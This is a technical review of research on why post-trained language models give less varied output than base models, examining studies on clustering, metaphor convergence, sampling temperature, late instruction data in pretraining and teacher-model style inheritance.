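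Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, report both diversity and quality. They sampled ten answers to each of a set of open-ended requests from real users and grouped them by meaning. Llama-3-8B averaged 8.13 clusters per request and its chat version 2.58. A separate reward model gave the base model's answers an average score of 1.28 and the chat model's 7.62. These averages don't show how many of the base model's 8.13 clusters contained a usable answer.

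Raw diversity figures can be misleading. Karouzos and colleagues report that on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the base model had an embedding distance of 0.41, among its highest on any task, but solved only 1.6 per cent of the problems on a single attempt.

The other case is summarisation. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that switching off the Think model's reasoning recovered no diversity on any task, but in their own table the distance on summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base's 0.353. Quality also fell, with a judge preferring the model's summary to the reference in 12.5 per cent of cases, down from 38.2, so the extra distance may come largely from bad summaries.

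On general requests, embedding distance and the Vendi score together hint at the same problem. For the Alpaca request set, the base model had a distance of 0.32 but a Vendi score of 2.2. If all 16 outputs were equally far apart, that distance would give a score of about 4. Two tight groups 0.6 apart would give about 1.8. The base model's outputs may have fallen largely into two kinds, perhaps answers and non-answers. One RL-Zero model had half the base model's distance on this task but almost the same Vendi score, 2.0, and the judge preferred its answers to the base model's 77 per cent of the time. The RL-Zero model may mainly have learned to answer more reliably.

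Late instruction data may reduce this kind of false variety before a base model is released. If so, a base model trained without such data would start with a higher diversity score and lose more of it in post-training, but part of the lost variety would be junk output.

### Narrowing among correct answers

To separate fewer errors from narrower answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again on correct answers only, for tasks where a program can check them. If $D_a$ is the distance among all answers and $D_c$ the distance among correct ones, then

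$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{chat}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{chat}}}$$

is the share of the drop that remains after the errors are removed. The table applies this formula to their averages for the base and Instruct models.

| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
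| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

Their own shares are within about ten points of these on every task except MBPP, where they report 38 per cent rather than 62. They may have swapped the two components there, since 38 and 62 add up to 100.

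On most of these tasks, more than half of the loss in diversity is a real narrowing among correct answers. HumanEval appears to be an exception, but the evidence is weak. The base solved only 14 per cent of the 164 problems in 16 attempts, so the comparison of correct programs covers at most 23 problems. The same difficulty affects the other tasks to a lesser degree. A problem counts towards the base's $D_c$ only if the base solved it at least twice, so the two models' correct answers come from partly different sets of problems.

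Some of the base model's variety also seems useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 56 to 80 per cent, while Think gained only 0.4 points. This method works only if the wrong answers are more scattered than the right ones, so the base model's samples together contained information that a single answer did not.

Two methods that combine a base model with its chat version support this for open-ended writing. Wang and colleagues switch between the two models from word to word, and report a 21.3 per cent joint improvement in diversity and quality over the best competing method. Peeperkorn and colleagues average the two models' predictions, using only tokens that are likely under the chat model. This made stories more diverse for four of the five model pairs without making them less realistic. Neither method should have worked this well if the base model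 contributed only noise.

### Different prompts, same weights

A base model and a chat model often need different prompts to perform the same task, so a gap between them may come partly from the prompt. Peeperkorn and colleagues handled this better than most by giving both models the same text to complete, which contained a writing prompt, the words "The story is as follows" and the opening of a human-written story. They also gave the chat model a separate version in its chat template.

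With identical prompts, the chat models were still significantly less diverse than the base models, so post-training's changes to the weights had themselves reduced diversity. Because the chat template usually reduced diversity further, a study that uses a template only for the chat model will overstate the effect of the weights.

The story openings were necessary because the base models otherwise often produced repetitive text or something that wasn't a story. But each of the 50 samples for a writing prompt began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story, so some of the measured variety came from people. This probably raised the scores of both models and made the gap between them look smaller.

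Prompts taken from the openings of human stories could also hide an effect of late data. OLMo 2 7B trained on FLAN questions and Stack Exchange answers in mid-training. If that narrowed its output, the effect should be strongest on prompts that look like questions or requests, whereas a story opening resembles ordinary web text. A base model might continue a story in many ways and still give much the same answer every time someone asks it for advice. A study of a base model such as Olmo 3, whose chat data was formatted as a request, a blank line and an answer, should also include prompts in that format.

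### Equal sampling settings are not neutral

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base is 1.0. Temperature $T$ changes a model's probabilities $p_i$ to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

so a value below 1 favours options that were already likely. Suppose a base model is torn between two openings, at 60 and 40 per cent, while the chat model is nearly certain, at 95 and 5. At a temperature of 0.6, the base's split becomes 66 and 34, and the chat model's becomes 99.3 and 0.7. The setting barely affects the base's choice but almost eliminates the chat model's second option.

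Nucleus sampling, which Peeperkorn and colleagues also used, can have a similar effect. It keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, here 95 per cent. If a chat model gives one token a probability of 96 per cent, that token is always chosen. When a base model is uncertain, the same threshold removes mostly unlikely tokens, which may make its text more coherent.

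Equal settings can thus widen the relative gap between an uncertain model and a confident one. But a temperature of 0.6 also makes the base model less diverse than it would be at its recommended setting, which narrows the absolute gap. Reporting results at several temperatures is better than looking for one fair value. Liu tested the Qwen3 chat model at several temperatures on 50 questions, with five samples each. The share of questions with a single cluster fell from 62 per cent at a temperature of 0.3 to 38 per cent at 1.5, so low temperature explains only part of the repetition.

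The same effect could distort comparisons between base checkpoints. If mid-training makes a model more certain about each token, sampling at a low temperature would exaggerate any difference between a Stage-1 checkpoint and the released base.

### What remains after these corrections

The table sets each main result beside what the developers have disclosed about the base. Cluster counts are out of ten.

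| Study | Base model | Instruction data before release | Measure | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B | Yes, with amounts | Embedding distance | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Liu | Qwen3-14B | Yes, amount unknown | Clusters by characters | 9.26 | 3.58 |
| Liu | Llama 3.1 8B | Not mentioned | Clusters by characters | 9.46 | 9.31 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Not mentioned | Clusters by meaning | 8.13 | 2.58 |
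| Peeperkorn and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | Yes, with amounts | Vendi score and others | Higher | Lower |

Post-training often removes a lot of diversity that the released base still had. Late data can't explain this loss by itself, because the base and the chat model built on it have both trained on that data. The loss also appears when both models get the same prompt, and on most of the tasks with checkable answers it appears even when only correct answers are counted. Its size depends heavily on the post-training recipe, and in the Tülu 3 result it is very small, at least under a crude measure.

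The size of the diversity gap between a base model and its chat version does not reliably indicate how much instruction data the base was trained on. The Qwen3 pair shows a far larger drop than the Llama and Tülu 3 pair under the same rule, although Qwen3 is the one with documented instruction data in pretraining. Heavy exposure in pretraining might be expected to make the later drop smaller, but differences in post-training could easily hide that effect.

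None of these comparisons measures what pretraining alone produces. Wang and colleagues define base models as "models without alignment tuning", which fairly describes how the term is used but covers only what happened after release. Karouzos and colleagues mention their base's mid-training but still count that base's diversity as 100 per cent. RL-Zero's 93 per cent therefore doesn't show how much diversity would survive if reinforcement learning started from a Stage-1 checkpoint.

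## Whether convergence in base models comes from pretraining or from late data

Most studies of output diversity assume that base models give varied output and look for a loss of diversity in post-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn to repeat themselves in pretraining, and that SFT only reveals and strengthens this tendency. Their experiments show that base models can strongly favour certain outputs under certain prompts. But all three base models they prompted are released checkpoints whose developers changed the data mix late in training, so these preferences may come from the late data rather than from general pretraining.

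### Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples

Fortier and colleagues first sampled post-trained Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models 50 times on each of 100 open-ended requests and computed the average cosine similarity between answers. For Olmo 3 7B, it was 0.79 after SFT and 0.83 in the final model. They concluded that convergence precedes preference training, so either SFT creates it or the base model already has it.

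The Tülu 3 figures fit this less well. The average similarity between the 8-billion-parameter model's answers rose from 0.71 after SFT to 0.80 after preference training, which is not a small increase. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used the same embedding model on other models' answers to up to 50 of the same requests. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because they answered the same request. An average of 0.71 is therefore weak evidence that the ideas in Tülu 3's answers had converged after SFT.

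The main experiment used metaphors, in which a model's choice of image is easy to see. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from the LIMA request set, plus 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of these metaphors was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used an image likely to influence the model's metaphors about them. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model for 100 metaphors on each test topic.

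The model still repeated certain images. It most often described time as a river, nostalgia as a photograph, doubt as a shadow and language as a map, while its answers for hope varied more. On average, the most common image made up 39 per cent of the answers on a topic. The model can't have learned these pairings from the fine-tuning data, so it must have learned them in base training. One small caveat is that Claude, Anthropic's chat model, wrote the added metaphors, so they may have taught the model a chat model's preferences along with the format.

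### One sandwich or seven

Next, Fortier and colleagues added a single metaphor for each test topic. When it used the image the model already used most, that image's average share rose from 39 to 69 per cent. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1 to 12 per cent of answers. The model did not adopt food images, such as time as a sandwich, at all. They conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it.

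Their own follow-up weakens the second half of that claim. With five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor in the data, the model started to use it. Those copies were well under 1 per cent of the examples, but the model went through the data 14 times, so five copies amounted to 70 exposures. The model seems to need a minimum number of exposures rather than being unable to pick up the metaphor. Late pretraining data from one teacher could repeat a metaphor far more than seven times, though the copies would be spread among billions of other tokens. A researcher could count such repetitions in Olmo 3's data, which is public.

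The food examples also had a side effect. When Fortier and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time training all the model's weights, one metaphor comparing nostalgia to a cupcake led to no cupcakes in the model's answers, but the share of answers using photographs fell by 47 points to 32 per cent. Sampling error on 100 answers is only about 6 points. Chance differences between training runs might explain more of the drop, but it suggests that the model's favourite metaphors are less fixed than the word "latent" implies.

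### Prompting base models towards stock images

The most direct evidence comes from base models with no fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B three kinds of prompt:

- a plain opening, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is";
- a few-shot prompt, which put three well-known metaphors, such as love as a battlefield, before the line to complete;
- an assistant prompt, which put "Sure! Happy to help." before the plain opening.

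The plain opening produced varied answers. Llama, for example, compared time to a rubber band and to a worm. Answers varied much less with the other two prompts. The table gives the most common image under the assistant prompt and its share of 100 answers.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
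| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

This shows that models can converge without post-training, but not that a base model converges by default, because the prompt strongly influenced the answers. In a further test on metaphors for time, when the few-shot prompt contained three common metaphors, 82 per cent of answers used a river and 17 per cent a thief. With three less conventional metaphors, the river fell to 27 per cent and the thief to 2, and the rest were spread over 26 other images. A base model that continues a list of clichés with another cliché is predicting well, whereas a chat model gives the river even when the user has supplied no clichés.

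The favourites also change between stages. After the fine-tuning described above, Llama's favourites for time and doubt were the same as in the base model under the assistant prompt, but those for nostalgia, language and hope were different. Olmo 3 also seems to stop comparing time to a thief. Fortier and colleagues print one answer about time from each of six post-trained Olmo 3 checkpoints, and all six compare it to a river, though the requests were worded differently, so this isn't a clean comparison. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several sets of associations and that prompts or fine-tuning data bring out different ones. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than saying that SFT reveals an existing convergence.

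### From "present in the base" to "learned in pretraining"

A base model has to guess what kind of document a prompt comes from. If $c$ is the kind of document, its distribution over continuations $y$ of a prompt $x$ is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c)$$

Including "Sure! Happy to help." in a prompt makes a conversation with an assistant much more likely than other kinds of document, so the answers depend on the assistant text the model has trained on. Some of that text comes from chatbot conversations posted on the web and, in Olmo 3, some comes from the 1.45 million Tülu 3 examples in mid-training. Late instruction data should therefore have the most influence on this prompt, which is also the one that made base models converge most.

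The released checkpoints aren't enough to tell whether convergence comes from pretraining in general or from late data, and only Olmo 3's developers state how much late instruction data they used. Fortier and colleagues observe that Qwen3 needed less guidance than the other models to converge, "possibly reflecting greater exposure to instruct-like samples during pretraining". If so, some of the convergence in a base model comes from data that resembles post-training data, and a claim about pretraining in general no longer follows. They state that they did not directly analyse any pretraining corpus.

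Late data could cause convergence in base models even though it makes up a small share of their training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects a model's own behaviour, reports that adding synthetic data later in training consistently changed the base model's behaviour more, and that most of the change came fairly early in mid-training. The study measured the rate of misaligned answers, so the result may not carry over to diversity, but it shows that late data can have an effect out of proportion to its share of training.

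### The case for ordinary web text

The simplest explanation is that these are stock images in human writing. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model trained on the web could do the same without learning it from a teacher model. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 80.5 per cent of 750 time metaphors from 15 chat models, and in 90.2 per cent of 2,150 from 43 others. They point out that training may have narrowed the models' output, but that the models may also be faithfully copying human habits.

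Llama is the best evidence for this reply. Meta mentions no instruction data in Llama's pretraining, and the final anneal it describes is short. Yet Llama had the highest share for any single image in the table, and its favourite images averaged 44 per cent over the five topics, compared with 46 for Olmo 3 and 41 for Qwen3. If late instruction data were the main cause of convergence, Llama would be expected to converge less than the other two. Deliberately adding such data therefore seems unnecessary for a strong preference for the river. However, Llama's web data runs to the end of 2023, so it may include text by ChatGPT that uses the same image.

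One gap in the reply is that nobody has measured how often people would choose the river when asked the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small pilot sample of human answers, but they suspected that language models had written most of them and didn't use the sample. Fortier and colleagues also mention a preliminary analysis in which an image's frequency in pretraining text could not by itself predict convergence, so if web text is the source, something besides frequency must contribute.

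Time is also an extreme case. Of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested on chat models, time produced the most similar answers from a single model. The headline figures of 76 to 87 per cent all come from this topic, and no other favourite in the table exceeds 56 per cent. A theory of convergence should also explain why the models choose different images for nostalgia and hope.

### A rival account based on SFT data

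Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, place the cause in the SFT data instead. They split a response into an idea $z$ and the text $y$ that expresses it, so that the post-training data has the distribution

$$p_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)=\sum_{z} r_x(z)\,h_x(y\mid z)$$

Here $h_x$ describes how to answer the prompt $x$ well once the idea is chosen, and $r_x$ describes how often each idea occurs. Developers want the model to learn $h_x$, but if the SFT data covers few ideas, the model also learns that narrow range.

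To test this, they generated stories beginning "Once upon a time" with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion. A judge model labelled eight features of each story, such as the location and the main character's name, and they measured the entropy of the labels. Stories became more varied with model size in base models but generally less varied in chat models. In their own training runs, using more SFT examples also reduced diversity. Fortier and colleagues could not have seen this effect because they used a fixed set of about a thousand examples.

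The two accounts are partly compatible. "Once upon a time" cues a story rather than an assistant's reply, so it resembles the plain opening that also drew varied output from Fortier and colleagues' base models. A base model could write thousands of different plots and still mostly use one metaphor for time when it imitates an assistant. SFT would then make the assistant setting permanent and narrow the range of ideas within it.

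The result also bears on late data. Qwen2.5's developers used chat models to write some of its pretraining text, yet its larger base models wrote more varied stories than its smaller ones. If that text had narrowed story writing the way supervised fine-tuning does, the narrowing should have been greatest in the larger models, which fit their data more closely. Late data might still narrow answers to requests, but this benchmark doesn't test those in base models.

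### Why models from different developers agree

Convergence occurs between models as well as within a single model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared 25 models on 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases when describing phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data pipelines or contamination with synthetic data might explain this, but say the exact causes are unclear.

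The low end of that range is no higher than the similarity Schaeffer and colleagues measured between different ideas, so some of the agreement comes simply from answering the same request. The models are also not interchangeable. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar of 1,250 answers to a request typically came from about 8 different models, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22.

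What remains could have at least three causes, and each predicts something different:

- **Shared web text.** Independent models should agree before mid-training begins, mainly on images that are common in human writing.
- **Shared teachers.** Agreement should increase after mid-training or SFT, most of all between a model and its own teachers, and it should include habits that are rare in human writing.
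- **Similar post-training.** Agreement should increase during preference training or reinforcement learning, even between models that share no teacher.

Olmo 3 shows how the second could work. Models from the Qwen family wrote or rewrote nearly a fifth of its mid-training mix, so a habit of Qwen's could enter the Allen Institute for AI's base model before any post-training. The metaphor results seem to fit, since Olmo 3 and Qwen3 both prefer the thief while Llama prefers the river. Let $p_v$ and $q_v$ be the shares of image $v$ in two models' answers. The probability that one random answer from each uses the same image is

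$$A=\sum_v p_v\,q_v$$

For time, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 would agree in at least 65 per cent of such pairs ($0.85\times0.76$), while Olmo 3 and Llama would agree in at most 24 per cent.

This can't establish that Olmo 3 learned to describe time as a thief from Qwen. Only two images dominate the topic, so at least two of the three models had to use the same one most often. All three models also match on doubt and on language, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 differ on nostalgia and hope. Qwen's share of the mix consists of rewritten mathematical pages, school problems, reading questions and reasoning traces, so it isn't an obvious source of metaphors about time. Qwen's influence through that data would more likely appear in how Olmo 3 explains something and in its sentence patterns.

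### What students inherit from their teachers

Several experiments show that style passes from teacher to student. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of two models wrote an answer. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on UltraChat, a set of dialogues written by ChatGPT. This reduced the classifier's accuracy from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50. They then fine-tuned copies of one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, on answers from two different teachers. The classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time.

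In these tests, the teacher mattered much more than the base model. UltraChat has also been used in late pretraining, as MiniCPM's developers mixed it into the decay phase. But SFT on a single teacher's answers is a far stronger intervention than a mid-training mix with varied teachers and more than a quarter ordinary web pages.

Base models have their own styles even before any such fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues could identify which of four base models had continued a web page with 87.3 per cent accuracy. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 were the hardest pair to tell apart, at 81.7 per cent, compared with at least 95.7 per cent for every other pair. The developers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 name no common teacher, so two base models can resemble each other without a documented one.

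A teacher model's style can also persist through further training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies teachers from sequences of three to five parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun, and corrects for similarities in style between candidate teachers. The method correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of 12 models that had undergone SFT on its answers and then further training by developers. It also correctly found no sign of R1 in the two Qwen2.5-Math base models from before that SFT.

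Ten of the 12 models had gone through reward-based training or self-play, and the other two had trained on more R1 answers, so the results don't show how well a signature survives SFT on a different teacher's answers, which often follows mid-training. The two base models had also seen teacher text, because their pretraining included question-answer data from an earlier Qwen chat model.

Part-of-speech patterns identify a teacher model better on some kinds of text than on others. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), these patterns identified the teacher in 67 per cent of answers to common-sense questions, compared with 48 per cent for word sequences, but word sequences did slightly better on general instructions. A student model can also resemble its teacher in style without matching its ability. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that students' reasoning and answers were close in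 length to their teachers', but the strongest teacher produced the weakest student.

All of this concerns style. A model could pick up another's sentence patterns and keep its own ideas, or even gain some. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found that training on another model's output can teach a model concepts missing from its own data, but can also make the models more alike. How much of the agreement between today's models comes from such training is still unknown.

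### The same prompts on three checkpoints

To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same metaphor prompts to three Olmo 3 checkpoints: one from the end of Stage 1, one after a web-only anneal, and one after the real mid-training. The released base is a reasonable substitute for the third, although it has also been through long-context training. If "high" means that answers fall mostly on a few images, the main patterns would be these:

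| Stage-1 | Web-only anneal | Released base | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | General pretraining |
| Low | High | High | Learning rate decay or further web text |
| Low | Low | High | Late data |

The first pattern would support Fortier and colleagues, though Stage-1 web text may include chatbot output. The prompts might also give different patterns. If the few-shot prompt produced convergence in all three checkpoints but the assistant prompt did so only in the released base, the stock images would have come from general pretraining, and late data would have trained the model to use them when it answers as an assistant.

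The same samples would test the teacher route. Let $A(\cdot,Q)$ be a checkpoint's agreement with one of its Qwen teachers, and $A(\cdot,L)$ its agreement with a Llama chat model. The quantity of interest is

$$\big[A(\text{released},Q)-A(\text{web},Q)\big]-\big[A(\text{released},L)-A(\text{web},L)\big]$$

A clearly positive value would mean that mid-training moved Olmo 3 towards Qwen in particular, while a value near zero would mean that it moved Olmo 3 towards chat models in general, or not at all. The prompts should include explanations of school problems, since Qwen's text is concentrated there. The part-of-speech method could check whether sentence patterns moved in the same direction.

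Repeating the original design takes 1,500 completions per checkpoint, each at most 30 tokens long, which needs very little compute. But with 100 answers per topic, the difference between two shares near 30 per cent would have a standard error of about 6 points, so topics such as hope would need closer to 1,000 answers. Only the web-only anneal requires new training. Even without it, it would be hard to attribute the convergence to late data if Stage 1 turned out to be as convergent as the released base.
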